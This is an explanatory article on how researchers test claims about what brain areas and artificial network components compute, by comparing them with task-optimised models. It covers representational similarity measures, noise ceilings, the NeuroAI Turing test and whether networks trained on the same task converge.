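# Testing claims about what network components compute by comparison with task-optimised models

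## What such a comparison is meant to test

Comparison with task-optimised models is a method for testing claims about what the parts of a neural network do. A neural network is a large set of simple units, each of which adds up the signals it receives through connections of varying strength and sends out a signal of its own. The term covers both brains, which are networks of living cells, and the artificial networks that run on computers and underlie most current AI systems. Researchers make similar claims about both kinds. A neuroscientist may say that a patch of cortex recognises faces, and an AI researcher may say that some part of a language model copies names from earlier in the text. Most such claims start from recordings of what a part's activity correlates with, and many explanations can fit the same correlation. One way to narrow them down is to build or train a second network to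 perform the supposed function and see whether its internal workings resemble those of the first.

The *target network* is the trained system that the claim is about, either a brain or an artificial network. The *reference model* is the network or algorithm of known purpose that researchers compare with it. A *component* is any part that someone claims has a function: a unit or neuron, a layer, a brain area, a circuit of units working together, or an attention head (a part of a language model that moves information from one word to another). A *representation* is the pattern of activity across a set of units and a set of inputs, and a *mechanism* is the sequence of internal steps that turns inputs into outputs. Two networks can have similar representations but different mechanisms, which is a large part of what makes these comparisons difficult.

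Often the reference model is a *task-optimised model*, an artificial network trained to perform a task rather than to reproduce recordings of the target. Training starts with random connection strengths (weights). The network receives an input, a program compares its output with the correct one, and a learning rule shifts each weight slightly in the direction that should reduce the error. These steps repeat until the network performs the task. The most common learning rule, back-propagation, calculates each weight's contribution to the error by working backwards from the output. The researcher chooses the task, the layout of the network (its architecture) and the learning rule, but training determines how the units between input and output respond. A resemblance between those units and real neurons is therefore interesting, unless the architecture guaranteed it.

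### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim about a component is that it carries information about some quantity X. To support this, a researcher shows that X can be decoded from the component's activity on inputs that weren't used to fit the decoder. This standard is easy to meet. The retina carries information about whose face is in view, since everything the brain learns about the face by sight comes through it, but nobody thinks that the retina recognises people.

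Saying that a component computes X is a stronger claim than saying that its activity tracks X. It means that the component takes in signals in which X is not yet explicit and produces a usable version of X, which later parts of the network rely on. Recording alone cannot establish this. The researcher has to follow the signals onwards or interfere with them, for example by ablation, which means removing or silencing a component and seeing what the network can no longer do. In The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, Grace Lindsay of New York University describes how her team found units in an image-recognition network that fired only when certain objects were present. When the team traced the flow of information, they found that those units had nothing to do with the network's ability to identify objects.

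The strongest claim is that a component has its form because the system was optimised for X, whether by training, evolution or learning within a lifetime. This implies that the component would look different if the system had been optimised for something else. Ablation cannot test this, because it shows only what the component does now. Testing it requires comparing other systems, some optimised for X and some not. The main reason for using artificial networks is that researchers can retrain them with a different goal, whereas they cannot rerun the evolution of the visual cortex.

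Katharina Dobs, a psychologist at Justus Liebig University Giessen, wanted to know why brain scans show areas of human visual cortex that respond more to faces than to other things. Her team trained one network to identify 450 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. Disabling certain units then hurt performance on either faces or objects, but not both. According to The Transmitter, the team concluded that the brain must acquire its face areas from experience. That goes further than the evidence, which shows that training on both tasks is enough to produce such a division in a network but leaves open whether the brain's division arose in the same way. The team's control is more informative. They also trained the network to categorise food, expecting no separate units for it because nobody knew of a food area in the brain. Separate units appeared anyway, and other groups have since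 found food areas in the human brain. The control therefore became a successful prediction, and it changed the claim by showing that the division was not peculiar to faces.

### A network trained to locate objects relative to the head

When the eyes move, the image of a still object slides across the retina, yet people can reach for the object accurately without watching their hand. The brain must combine the image's position on the retina with the direction of the eyes. If the head stays still, an object's direction relative to the head is its direction on the retina plus the direction of gaze. People with damage to the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the brain, can see objects but misreach for them, so researchers had reason to look for this computation there.

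Andersen and Zipser (1988), in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, describe recordings from area 7a, a part of this region, in monkeys. The monkey looked at one of nine points while a light flashed at the same place on its retina each time. Each neuron kept a fixed receptive field, the patch of retina from which light can drive it, but most neurons responded more strongly for some directions of gaze than for others. The two researchers modelled a neuron's firing rate *A* as a product:

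*A* = *G*(*eₓ*, *e_y*) × *W*(*rₓ*, *r_y*)

Here *W* is the response to a stimulus at retinal position *r*, and *G* is a gain that depends on eye position *e*. A plot of responses across the nine directions of gaze is the neuron's gain field. Many gain fields were roughly planar, meaning that the response rose steadily as gaze moved in one direction, such as up and to the left. Andersen (1989) imagines a cell whose receptive field is 10 degrees to the left of the point of gaze and which responds only when the animal looks 10 degrees to the right. This cell fires only for objects straight ahead of the head, but misses them whenever the eyes point elsewhere. Andersen and his colleagues never found a neuron in area 7a that signalled an object's position relative to the head for every direction of gaze, but the population as a whole carried enough information to work out that position.

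The model came about partly by accident. In January 1987 Zipser, a cognitive scientist in San Diego, was studying back-propagation and wanted to train a network to add two vectors. A single layer of units could have done this nearly linear task, but he used a network with a hidden layer between input and output. In the version that Andersen and Zipser describe, the input was a 10-by-10 grid of retinal units, spaced 8 degrees apart, and four units for eye position. The output units gave the object's position relative to the head. After about 1,000 training trials the error had fallen below the spacing of the grid. Much like neurons in area 7a, the hidden units now had large receptive fields that stayed fixed on the retina, and eye position raised or lowered their responses.

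*The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation* (Zipser, 1989) compares how often planar gain fields occur in a model's hidden units and in neurons. For total activity, which includes firing without a stimulus, all the hidden units had planar gain fields, compared with 80% of the neurons. For the visual response alone, the model's result depended on how its output units coded position. When their activity rose or fell steadily across space, 78% of hidden units had planar or steadily sloping gain fields. When each output unit preferred one location, 36% did, compared with 55% of the neurons. The comparison is not a very hard test of the model, because the modeller is free to choose either output code and the neurons' figure lies between the two results.

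No hidden unit reproduced the peaked gain fields of 22% of the neurons. Andersen and Zipser suggest that these cells may take no part in the transformation. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing that the cells did not fit. Zipser estimated that the hidden units could account for about half of the neurons.

Of the three claims, this result supports the claim that area 7a computes head-centred position. The recordings had already shown that the area carries the information. The model shows that units of this kind are good enough to serve as the middle step of the computation. Together with the effects of brain damage, this makes it reasonable to think that area 7a performs the computation, though nobody had shown that later areas use its signals in this way. The model does not settle whether the neurons look as they do *because* the brain has been optimised for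 the task. Testing that would require networks that Zipser did not train.

### How much a match should change a belief

Write *H* for the claim that the target was optimised for X, and *M* for the observation that it matches networks optimised for X. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(*H* | *M*) / P(not-*H* | *M*) = P(*H*) / P(not-*H*) × P(*M* | *H*) / P(*M* | not-*H*)

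The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the chance of a match if the claim is true divided by the chance of a match if it is false. The numbers below are invented for a case where someone starts out 50% confident in the claim and 90% of networks optimised for X show the feature.

| Networks optimised for something else that also show it | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a match | Confidence after no match |
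|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| 30% | 3 | 75% | 13% |
| 5% | 18 | 95% | 10% |

The match is equally good in all three rows, but the rows differ in how often the rivals match too. Depending on how often they do, the researcher has either learned almost nothing or nearly settled the question. In the top row, a failure to match would be more informative than a match.

For area 7a, most of the evidence concerns the top of the fraction, which is how often a network trained on the proposed task comes to resemble the area. Zipser reports that any training signal containing an object's head-centred location produced hidden units like the neurons in area 7a. Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan (1990), in *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a*, replaced back-propagation with a rule that sends one overall reward signal to every unit, which is easier to imagine in a brain.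 They got very similar units, so the resemblance doesn't depend on back-propagation. But all these networks were trained to find head-centred location. The results show that such training reliably produces the resemblance, but not how often training on a different task would.

Part of that answer follows from the model's own equations. A hidden unit's output is

*o* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R* + *E* + *θ*))

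where *R* is the weighted input from the retina, *E* the weighted input from the eye-position units and *θ* a constant. The function always rises as its input rises. Eye position can therefore push the whole response up or down, but it cannot move the place on the retina where the response peaks. If the eye-position inputs are linear, total activity for a fixed stimulus must also slope in a single direction across the different directions of gaze. Any network with this layout will have receptive fields fixed on the retina and responses that depend on eye position, whatever its task, and even with random weights. For those features the bottom of the fraction is close to 100%, and the perfect score for planar total activity is not surprising.

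Training made the receptive fields smoother and more likely to have a single main peak. However, Andersen and Zipser note that the most complicated receptive fields among the real neurons looked more like those of untrained units. Mazzoni and colleagues also thought that the brain-like properties might come from the layered architecture together with training on correct answers. A fairer test of the strongest claim would be to train the same network on the same inputs to do a different job, such as reporting eye position alone, and then compare only the features that the architecture does not determine. The same doubt applies to grid cells, neurons that fire in a lattice pattern as an animal moves around, which have also appeared in trained networks.

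There are also difficulties with the top of the fraction, the probability of a match if the claim is true. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, point out that many architectures could in principle solve a task by any algorithm, so it needs explaining why a trained network should arrive at the brain's. If it often does not, a mismatch is weak evidence against the claim. The bottom of the fraction is the match rate averaged over all the rivals, weighted by their plausibility, but an estimate of it leaves out any rival that nobody thought to train. Both parts also depend on how the match is measured. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, ask that a method predict the target's activity accurately and also have specificity, the ability to tell the target's mechanism from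 alternatives. A similarity score that is high for almost any pair of networks raises the rivals' match rate too.

### Three set-ups

Researchers make these comparisons in three main settings. In one, they compare an artificial model with a brain, as Zipser and Andersen did. They know what the model was trained for but can only conjecture what the brain was optimised for. Recordings from the brain are noisy and cover a small fraction of its neurons, and researchers are limited in what they can remove from a living brain to see what happens.

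When researchers compare an artificial network with a reference algorithm, the network they are studying is itself a program. It might be a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, trained on a problem for which the best possible procedure is already known. Researchers can inspect and ablate every unit, and they know what the task is. The comparison is meant to test whether the network carries out that procedure or gets similar answers another way.

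A known-answer test evaluates the method of comparison. Researchers take a system whose mechanism they already know, often because they built it, and check whether the method identifies that mechanism and rejects the wrong ones. By repeating this over many systems, they can measure how often the method reports a match when the mechanisms are the same and how often it does so when they differ. These measured rates can replace the invented values in the table above.

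## How the match between two networks is measured

Zipser compared his hidden units with neurons by sorting both into types of gain field and counting each type. This works when the researcher knows beforehand which feature to look for. Most later studies show the same stimuli to both networks and reduce the comparison to one number. Researchers can calculate this number in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of networks because each method is insensitive to different kinds of difference.

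The calculations start from two tables of responses, *X* and *Y*. *X* has a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit of one network, and *Y* has the same for the other network. Both tables must list the same stimuli in the same order, but the networks can have different numbers of units. Each column is assumed to average zero. ‖*X*‖ is the overall size of *X* (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and *X*ᵀ is *X* with its rows and columns swapped.

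For example, networks A and B might each have two units. In network A, four stimuli give the responses (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which form the corners of a square. Network B responds the same way except that its second unit is ten times weaker, so its responses are (1, 0), (0, 0.1), (−1, 0) and (0, −0.1), which form a thin diamond.

### Predicting one network from the other

A common method in neuroscience is to predict each unit of the target as a weighted sum of the model's units. If *X* holds the model's responses and *Y* the target's, ridge regression finds the weights *B* that minimise

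‖*Y* − *XB*‖² + *λ*‖*B*‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and *λ* sets how heavily. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, follow the usual procedure of choosing *λ* and fitting the weights on some of the stimuli, then predicting the responses to the held-out stimuli. A target unit's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual responses, and a layer's predictivity is the median score over all target units. They report the model's highest-scoring layer.

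Without the penalty, regression predicts perfectly in both directions in the example, since a weight of 10 or 0.1 turns one network into the other. With the penalty set at *λ* = 0.1 and all four stimuli used for fitting, the weight that should be 10 comes out at 1.67, and B explains only 31% of the variance of A's second unit. A explains over 99% of the variance of B's second unit. The *correlation* between predicted and actual responses is still 1 in both directions, because correlation ignores overall scale. Two studies could therefore report "ridge predictivity" of 0.31 and 1 for the same unit, if one used variance explained and the other used correlation.

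A more serious problem arises when units outnumber stimuli. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove that a measure unaffected by invertible linear changes gives the same score to all networks whose responses have as many independent dimensions as there are stimuli. With 1,000 units and 500 images, some weighting of the units will usually fit any target exactly on those images, so testing on new stimuli is essential.

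Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore all invertible linear changes to a network's activity. The argument for ignoring them is that a later layer can undo any such change by adjusting its own weights, which leaves the network's output the same. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to these changes, and that networks trained from different random weights tend to agree on which directions of activity are large. A measure that ignores scale misses this similarity. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a rescaling step inside many artificial networks, is an invertible linear change and does alter what a network does.

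### Comparing the arrangement of responses

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) involves no fitting. For each network, the researcher calculates how far apart the responses to every pair of stimuli are and puts the results in a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. The score is the correlation between the entries of the two matrices:

RSA(*X*, *Y*) = Corr(RDM(*X*), RDM(*Y*))

Rotating all the responses together or adding a constant to a unit does not change the distances between responses, but weakening a single unit does. In network A, neighbouring corners are 1.41 apart and opposite corners are 2 apart. In network B, one pair of opposite corners is still 2 apart, but the other pair is only 0.2 apart. The two sets of distances have a correlation of 0.09. Squaring the distances first, as some researchers do, raises this to 0.38, so an RSA score means little unless the study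 also reports how it measured distance.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) also works through pairs of stimuli, but with dot products in place of distances. The dot product of two responses is large when the same units respond strongly to both stimuli. *XX*ᵀ contains these products for one network and *YY*ᵀ for the other, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is written out as one long list. Kornblith and colleagues show that this equals

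CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

In the example, *X*ᵀ*X* has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, *Y*ᵀ*Y* has 2 and 0.02, and *Y*ᵀ*X* has 2 and 0.2, with zeros everywhere else. The top of the fraction is 2² + 0.2² = 4.04. The bottom is √8 × √4.0004, or about 5.66, so CKA is about 0.71.

Rotating or reflecting the responses, or scaling them all by the same factor, leaves CKA the same. CKA changes when some units are scaled relative to others or when a recording includes near-duplicate units. If someone recorded A's first unit three times, the CKA between that recording and the original A would fall to 0.89, even though the network had not changed. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) analyses this sensitivity in general and shows that a high linear CKA implies high similarity under ridge regression and a suitably scaled Procrustes measure. As the example shows, a perfect regression fit does not imply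 a CKA near 1.

Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after rotating or reflecting one network's responses to lie as close as possible to the other's. After scaling both tables to an overall size of 1, it is

*d* = min over *Q* of ‖*X* − *YQ*‖

where *Q* is any rotation or reflection. For A and B the distance is 0.67, on a scale from 0 for identical shapes to 1.41. If the networks have different numbers of units, the researcher can pad the smaller table with columns of zeros. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) gives this distance a practical meaning. After suitable normalisation, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that linear decoders reading from the two networks will give similar outputs, averaged over the quantities that someone might want to decode.

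Procrustes distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from one network to another is never longer than the route through a third. This matters when sorting many networks into groups. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) found that an existing score violated the inequality for 17 of 1,128 pairs in a set of brain recordings and for about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs of artificial networks.

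### Matching single units

None of the measures so far depends on which unit responds to what. If each unit in a copy of network A responded to a mixture of what the two original units respond to, the Procrustes distance between A and the copy would be zero. But claims about components are often claims about single units. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) wanted a measure that would detect this difference without depending on the arbitrary order in which researchers number the units.

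If both networks have the same number of units, each unit can simply have one partner, and the best set of partners is the one with the highest average correlation. For networks of different sizes, Khosla and Williams let a unit divide itself between several partners. If *rᵢⱼ* is the correlation between unit *i* in one network and unit *j* in the other, the score is

*s* = max over *P* of Σ *Pᵢⱼ* *rᵢⱼ*

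where *Pᵢⱼ* is the share of the match that goes to this pair. The shares for each unit of the first network must add up to 1/*Nₓ*, and those for each unit of the second to 1/*N_y*, where *Nₓ* and *N_y* are the numbers of units. Every unit therefore counts equally and none can go unmatched. A simpler rule would give each unit its most similar partner, even if other units had already chosen that partner. Under that rule, a very large network would resemble almost everything, because any unit could find a good partner somewhere in it.

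The table compares network A with B, and also with a copy of A whose responses have a 45-degree rotation.

| Measure | Second unit ten times weaker | Responses rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without penalty (variance explained) | 1 | 1 |
| RSA (plain distances) | 0.09 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Soft-matching correlation | 1 | 0.71 |

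Khosla and Williams found that the tuning of single units is more alike across networks than expected by chance, even in deep layers, and in brains as well as artificial networks. A matching score can therefore detect similarity between single units. However, all the scores in the table describe only activity and do not show whether later layers can use it. Researchers can test this by model stitching, which joins part of one network to part of another.

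### Networks that unfold in time

In a recurrent network, units feed their activity back into the network, so a computation takes many steps. Researchers can still apply CKA or Procrustes distance by treating each run as a fixed trace, as *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) describes. But they usually want to know whether the same rule moves the activity from one step to the next in both networks.

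Suppose network A's four responses, which form the corners of a square, are states that a network passes through. One network might move around the square one corner at a time, while another jumps to the opposite corner at every step. If each network is run from all four corners, both visit the same four states, so a comparison that ignores the order of the states can't distinguish them.

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to compare the rules. The researcher samples activity over time from both networks and places it in a space with more dimensions, often by adding copies of the state at earlier steps. In this larger space a linear rule can approximate a nonlinear one. The next step is to fit a matrix *A* for each network that predicts the following state from the current one. The distance is then

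*d* = min over *C* of ‖*A_X* − *C* *A_Y* *C*⁻¹‖

where *C* is again any rotation or reflection. In the example no added dimensions are necessary. One matrix is a quarter-turn and the other a half-turn, no choice of *C* brings them together, and the distance is 2.

DSA requires several choices that can affect the result. The 2024 study of recurrent networks used 33 delayed copies of the state, spaced six steps apart. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), whose models process six frames per trial, first reduces the activity to its main directions of variation. A network's activity also depends on its input as well as its own rule, and the Kempner Institute's *InputDSA* tries to separate the two. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) presents a version of DSA that requires less computation.

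### Noise ceilings and differences between animals

A neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from one presentation to the next. No model can predict this random variation, so even a perfect model scores below 1. The highest score it could reach is called the noise ceiling.

To estimate it, researchers present each stimulus many times and split the trials into two halves. Let *t* be the neuron's true average response to each stimulus, *s₁* and *s₂* the averages over the two halves, and *p* a model's prediction. If the correlations are high, Corr(*p*, *s*) is roughly Corr(*p*, *t*) × Corr(*t*, *s*), and Corr(*s₁*, *s₂*) is roughly the square of Corr(*t*, *s*). Dividing the model's raw score by √Corr(*s₁*, *s₂*) therefore estimates how well it would have predicted the true response. But the weights came from noisy recordings too. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model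 Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, correct for both sources of noise:

corrected score = Corr(*p₁*, *s₂*) / √(Corr(*p₁*, *p₂*) × Corr(*s₁*, *s₂*))

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the model's predictions after fitting to each half of the trials. Half the trials give a noisier estimate than the full set, so the Spearman-Brown correction first replaces each correlation *r* under the root with 2*r*/(1 + *r*).

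As an invented example, suppose the two halves of a neuron's data correlate at 0.5. The correction raises this to 0.67, and the noise ceiling is its square root, about 0.82. If the model's raw score is 0.6 and the corrected agreement between its two sets of predictions is 0.96, the final score is 0.6 / √(0.96 × 0.67), or 0.75. The method is less trustworthy for unreliable neurons. If the two halves correlate negatively, the formula requires the square root of a negative number.

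Brain scans often have too few repetitions for this. Thobani and colleagues had three trials per image in their human data, and calculated the share of variance that a perfect model could explain as *q*² / (*q*² + 1/*n*), where *q* is the ratio of signal to noise on a single trial and *n* is the number of trials. When *q* is 1 and *n* is 3, this share is 75%. The formula corrects for noise in the responses being predicted, but not for noise in the responses used to predict them, which becomes a problem when researchers use one brain's responses to predict another's.

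A noise ceiling describes a single animal, but healthy animals of the same species also differ from each other. Researchers can measure this difference by replacing the model with a second animal and predicting the first animal's responses from the second's, with the same mapping and corrections. Feather and colleagues note that this consistency between animals is typically lower than the noise ceiling. If each animal contributes too few neurons, researchers predict each animal's responses from the pooled neurons of the others.

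A model's low score can look much better when compared with the score between animals. *Task-Optimized Convolutional Recurrent Networks Align with Tactile Processing in the Rodent Brain* (2025) compares models with recordings from mice that sensed objects with their whiskers. The average RSA score between one mouse and the pooled others was only 0.175, so a model that scored 0.175 would be as close to a mouse as the other mice are. But the study used only six stimuli, which gives an RDM with 15 separate entries, and a poor model can easily match so few.

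### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Feather and colleagues propose a version of the Turing test in which a model passes if it differs from an animal no more than animals differ from each other. The comparison covers internal activity as well as behaviour, whereas Turing's original test covered only behaviour.

In the formal definition, the researcher picks any measure of distance, then computes the distances between every pair of animals and the distances between the model and each animal. The researcher then tests statistically whether both sets of distances could have come from the same distribution. The model passes if there is no significant difference and the model's distances to the animals are not systematically larger than the distances between animals. A model of the whole organism also has to pass on behaviour, while a model of one brain area can pass for that area alone.

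Feather and colleagues judge current models by how near they come to the consistency between animals:

| Recordings | Current models |
|---|---|
| Macaque inferior temporal cortex (object vision) and human brain scans during natural viewing | About 90% of the consistency between individuals |
| Mouse visual cortex | Nearly 90% |
| Rodent medial entorhinal cortex (navigation) | Close to the consistency between animals |
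| Macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex (predicting how a scene will unfold) | Far below it |
| Human hearing and language | Below it |

No model passes the statistical test in the definition for a whole brain. Feather and colleagues think that models have more or less exhausted what one widely used set of macaque recordings can show, and that researchers should move on to harder datasets. The figures in the table mostly compare average scores from earlier studies, which isn't the same as passing the test.

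Feather and colleagues discuss the objection that the test is too lenient. With few neurons or stimuli, animals look less alike than they really are, which makes the test easier to pass. They answer that the problem is with the data, and that researchers can check whether consistency rises as they record more. That is fair, but the definition is also weak because a model passes when the test finds no difference, and small studies often miss real differences. With three animals, there are three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal. A standard two-sided rank test comparing three numbers with three others cannot give a p-value below 0.1. At the usual threshold of 0.05, even a very poor model would therefore meet the statistical condition, and only the comparison of averages would count against it.

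A model can also match each animal more closely than the animals match each other. This may be because the data are poor, or because the model resembles an average brain, which is closer to each animal's brain than any other individual's is. Researchers can also choose which measure to use, and each measure is a different test. A model that differed from an animal as B differs from A in the worked example would score perfectly on unpenalised regression and poorly on RSA.

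### Transforms between animals

Thobani and colleagues suggest that a model of the mouse should be compared with a mouse using the same kind of mapping needed to turn one mouse's responses into another's, and no more. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between subjects in a population as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of it. One-to-one matching, for instance, is stricter than linear regression, because one-to-one matchings are only some of the possible linear mappings.

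Since each animal's brain responses can be predicted from another's, the researcher also has to predict the model's responses from the brain's. A model may contain features that the brain lacks. When the researcher predicts the brain from the model, regression gives those features weights near zero, so they don't lower the model's score. They lower it only when the researcher predicts the model from the brain.

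To see what such mappings look like, Thobani and colleagues first built a population of simulated animals in which they could record everything. Each "animal" was a copy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, trained without labels on small images as a model of mouse visual cortex. The copies differed in their initial random weights and the order of their training images. The researchers made the units noisy, like neurons. Each unit turned its summed input into its output with a smooth activation function, softplus(*x*) = ln(1 + *e*ˣ).

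Thobani and colleagues expected linear regression to map well between the same layers of different copies of a network, but it did only moderately well in the middle layers because of the activation function. Before the function is applied, the summed inputs in one copy are close to a linear mapping of those in another. The function then changes each unit's response nonlinearly, which breaks the linear relation, but the relation returns in the next layer's summed inputs. They call this zippering, because the copies separate and rejoin at every layer. Their zippering transform reverses the activation function, applies a fitted linear mapping and then reapplies the function. It predicted responses much better than linear regression did. A flexible seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns was not substantially better, so the transform was probably near the best possible.

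Thobani and colleagues also scored each method for specificity, which they ask for alongside accuracy. For a set of responses *i* from one layer of one copy, the score is

*s*(*i*) = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is its average dissimilarity to the same layer in other copies and *b* its average dissimilarity to the other layers. The mean over all layers and copies is the method's score. With invented numbers, a method that gives 0.2 within a layer and 0.6 between layers scores 0.67. A very strict method might find nearly everything dissimilar, say 0.7 and 0.8, and score only 0.13.

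Soft matching did worse than linear regression on both accuracy and specificity, because it often failed to match the same layer across two copies. The seven-layer network did match the same layer but blurred the differences between layers. The zippering transform had the highest specificity of the mapping methods and also beat RSA. These results are good evidence against many researchers' assumption that a stricter method is always better at telling mechanisms apart.

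The mouse data came from 31 animals and six brain areas, with 118 visual stimuli shown 50 times each. The activation function for these data is unknown, so Thobani and colleagues used a version of zippering that approximates it. Much as in the simulation, soft matching was worst at predicting a held-out mouse, linear regression was better and approximate zippering was best. Soft matching again had lower specificity than the other two. When models predicted mice, strict methods separated four candidate models more clearly than flexible methods did. When mice predicted models, flexible methods separated the candidates more clearly. Averaged over both directions, the methods separated them about equally well.

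The researchers also compared human brain scans across seven visual areas, using 1,000 images. Ridge regression was the most accurate and specific method, and zippering came close but did not improve on it. They suggest that brain scans are too coarse to show the effect of the activation function, which is plausible because each measurement pools many neurons. Predicting in both directions did help to separate models. Regression from model to brain, used in earlier work, had not distinguished ordinary networks from topographic ones, which learn under pressure to place units with similar responses near each other. Regression from brain to model separated them strongly and favoured topographic networks with a moderate amount of this pressure.

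To calculate specificity, researchers must decide beforehand which responses belong to the same area. In a simulated network the layers are known, but in a brain the boundaries come from earlier maps, and even the number of identifiable areas can vary between people. If a map wrongly divides one area in two, a method that correctly finds the halves alike will score lower for it. Thobani and colleagues argue that a systematic search for the strictest accurate mapping could reveal the boundaries by showing which groups of neurons correspond across animals. They have not yet done this search and have only compared a handful of familiar methods. The method also assumes that different random weights produce differences similar to those between real animals, and they do not know whether this is true.

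Predicting the model from the brain also assumes that the recording is reasonably complete. If the electrodes miss the neurons that carry some feature, a correct model will seem to have a feature that the brain lacks. The specificity score measures how well a method tells one area from another, which is probably easier than telling a correct model of an area from a wrong one. When Han and colleagues used artificial networks of known architecture as targets, regression sometimes scored the wrong architecture highest.

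## Whether optimising for the same task produces the same mechanism

A good measure of similarity is useful only if networks trained on the same task tend to learn the same mechanism. Researchers can check this by training many networks on one task and comparing them with each other.

### Why hard tasks might leave few solutions

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins made the main argument for convergence in 2024 and called it the contravariance principle. A network of a given size has fewer ways to solve a harder task, so any two networks that solve it are more likely to be alike. For example, far fewer settings of the weights let a network classify photographs of a thousand kinds of object than let it distinguish a black image from a white one.

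Cao and Yamins kept the idea informal. *Contravariance Theory*, which Yamins co-wrote, proves versions of it for layered networks. One proof concerns ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its summed input is negative and outputs that input otherwise, so its graph has a kink at zero. A unit counts as "used" if its summed input falls on both sides of zero across the task's inputs and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. Linear mappings can stretch and mix responses, but they cannot remove a kink. So if linear mappings turn one network's summed inputs exactly into the other's at two successive layers, every used unit in the earlier layer must match a unit in the other network, apart from a change of scale.

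The difficulty of the task determines how many units this covers. If a layer has *d* units, and no network of that design can do the task using fewer than *m* units in the layer, then at least *m*/*d* of the units have counterparts. For a layer of 100 units, the theorem guarantees counterparts for at least 60% of them if the task needs 60 units, but only 5% if it needs 5.

A further theorem assumes only that two networks agree at the last layer. If neither has redundant units, they also agree at the earlier layers, except for some weight settings that would have zero probability if weights were drawn at random. *Contravariance Theory* concludes that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable".

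That goes far beyond what anyone has measured, since nobody knows how many redundant units brains or large artificial networks have. The paper speculates that brains avoid redundancy to save energy, and argues that large language models must use their extra units because the models keep improving as they grow. Training also doesn't draw weights at random, so it could favour the exceptional settings, although according to the paper there is no apparent reason why it should. Researchers could estimate *m*/*d* by narrowing or pruning layers until performance drops.

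### One function from many hidden layers

The case against convergence is easiest to see in a network with two layers of weights and no activation function. Its hidden units respond to an input *x* with *h* = *W₁x*, and its output is *y* = *W₂W₁x*. Take any invertible matrix *T*, replace *W₁* with *TW₁* and replace *W₂* with *W₂T*⁻¹. The output is now

*y* = *W₂T*⁻¹*TW₁x* = *W₂W₁x*

The function hasn't changed, but the hidden units now respond with *Th* instead of *h*.

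Suppose the task is to add two numbers, *x₁* and *x₂*. In a separate network, each hidden unit copies one number and the output adds them with weights (1, 1). We can turn this into a mixed network by multiplying the hidden responses by *T*, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the output weights by *T*⁻¹, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The mixed network's hidden units respond with 2*x₁* + *x₂* and *x₁* + *x₂*, and its output weights are (0, 1). For the input (3, 4), the hidden responses are (3, 4) in the separate network and (10, 7) in the mixed one, and both networks output 7. Ablating the first hidden unit stops the separate network from adding correctly but has no effect on the mixed network's output.

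| Network | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Output weights | Added error from noisy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | *x₁* | *x₂* | 1, 1 | 6 |
| Mixed | 2*x₁* + *x₂* | *x₁* + *x₂* | 0, 1 | 9 |
| Sum-only | *x₁* + *x₂* | silent | 1, 0 | 4 |

Networks that compute different things can also have the same hidden activity. If the separate network's output weights change from (1, 1) to (1, −1), it subtracts instead of adding, but its hidden layer stays the same. No measure of hidden activity would distinguish the adding network from the subtracting one.

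Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every possible solution for networks of this kind. Invertible matrices don't produce all of them, because a network can also discard information the task doesn't need, as the sum-only network does. If the weights are unconstrained, the hidden responses can have almost any arrangement. In a task that linked items to their places in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the hidden responses in the shape of an elephant, and the outputs were still correct. They call such representations task-agnostic. If the weights are as small as the task allows, the training data determine the arrangement except for rotation and reflection, and the representation is task-specific. The same is true if the hidden activity and output weights together are as small as possible.

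They then applied the usual measures while moving at random among the solutions. Regression scores depended mainly on which kind of solution the networks had, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function. Task-agnostic networks predicted other networks well even when the others computed a different function. Here too, the score depends on which network predicts the other. In the table, the separate network predicts the sum-only network perfectly, but if the two inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the sum explains only half the variance of each unit in the separate network. RSA scores drifted unpredictably whenever one of the networks was task-agnostic.

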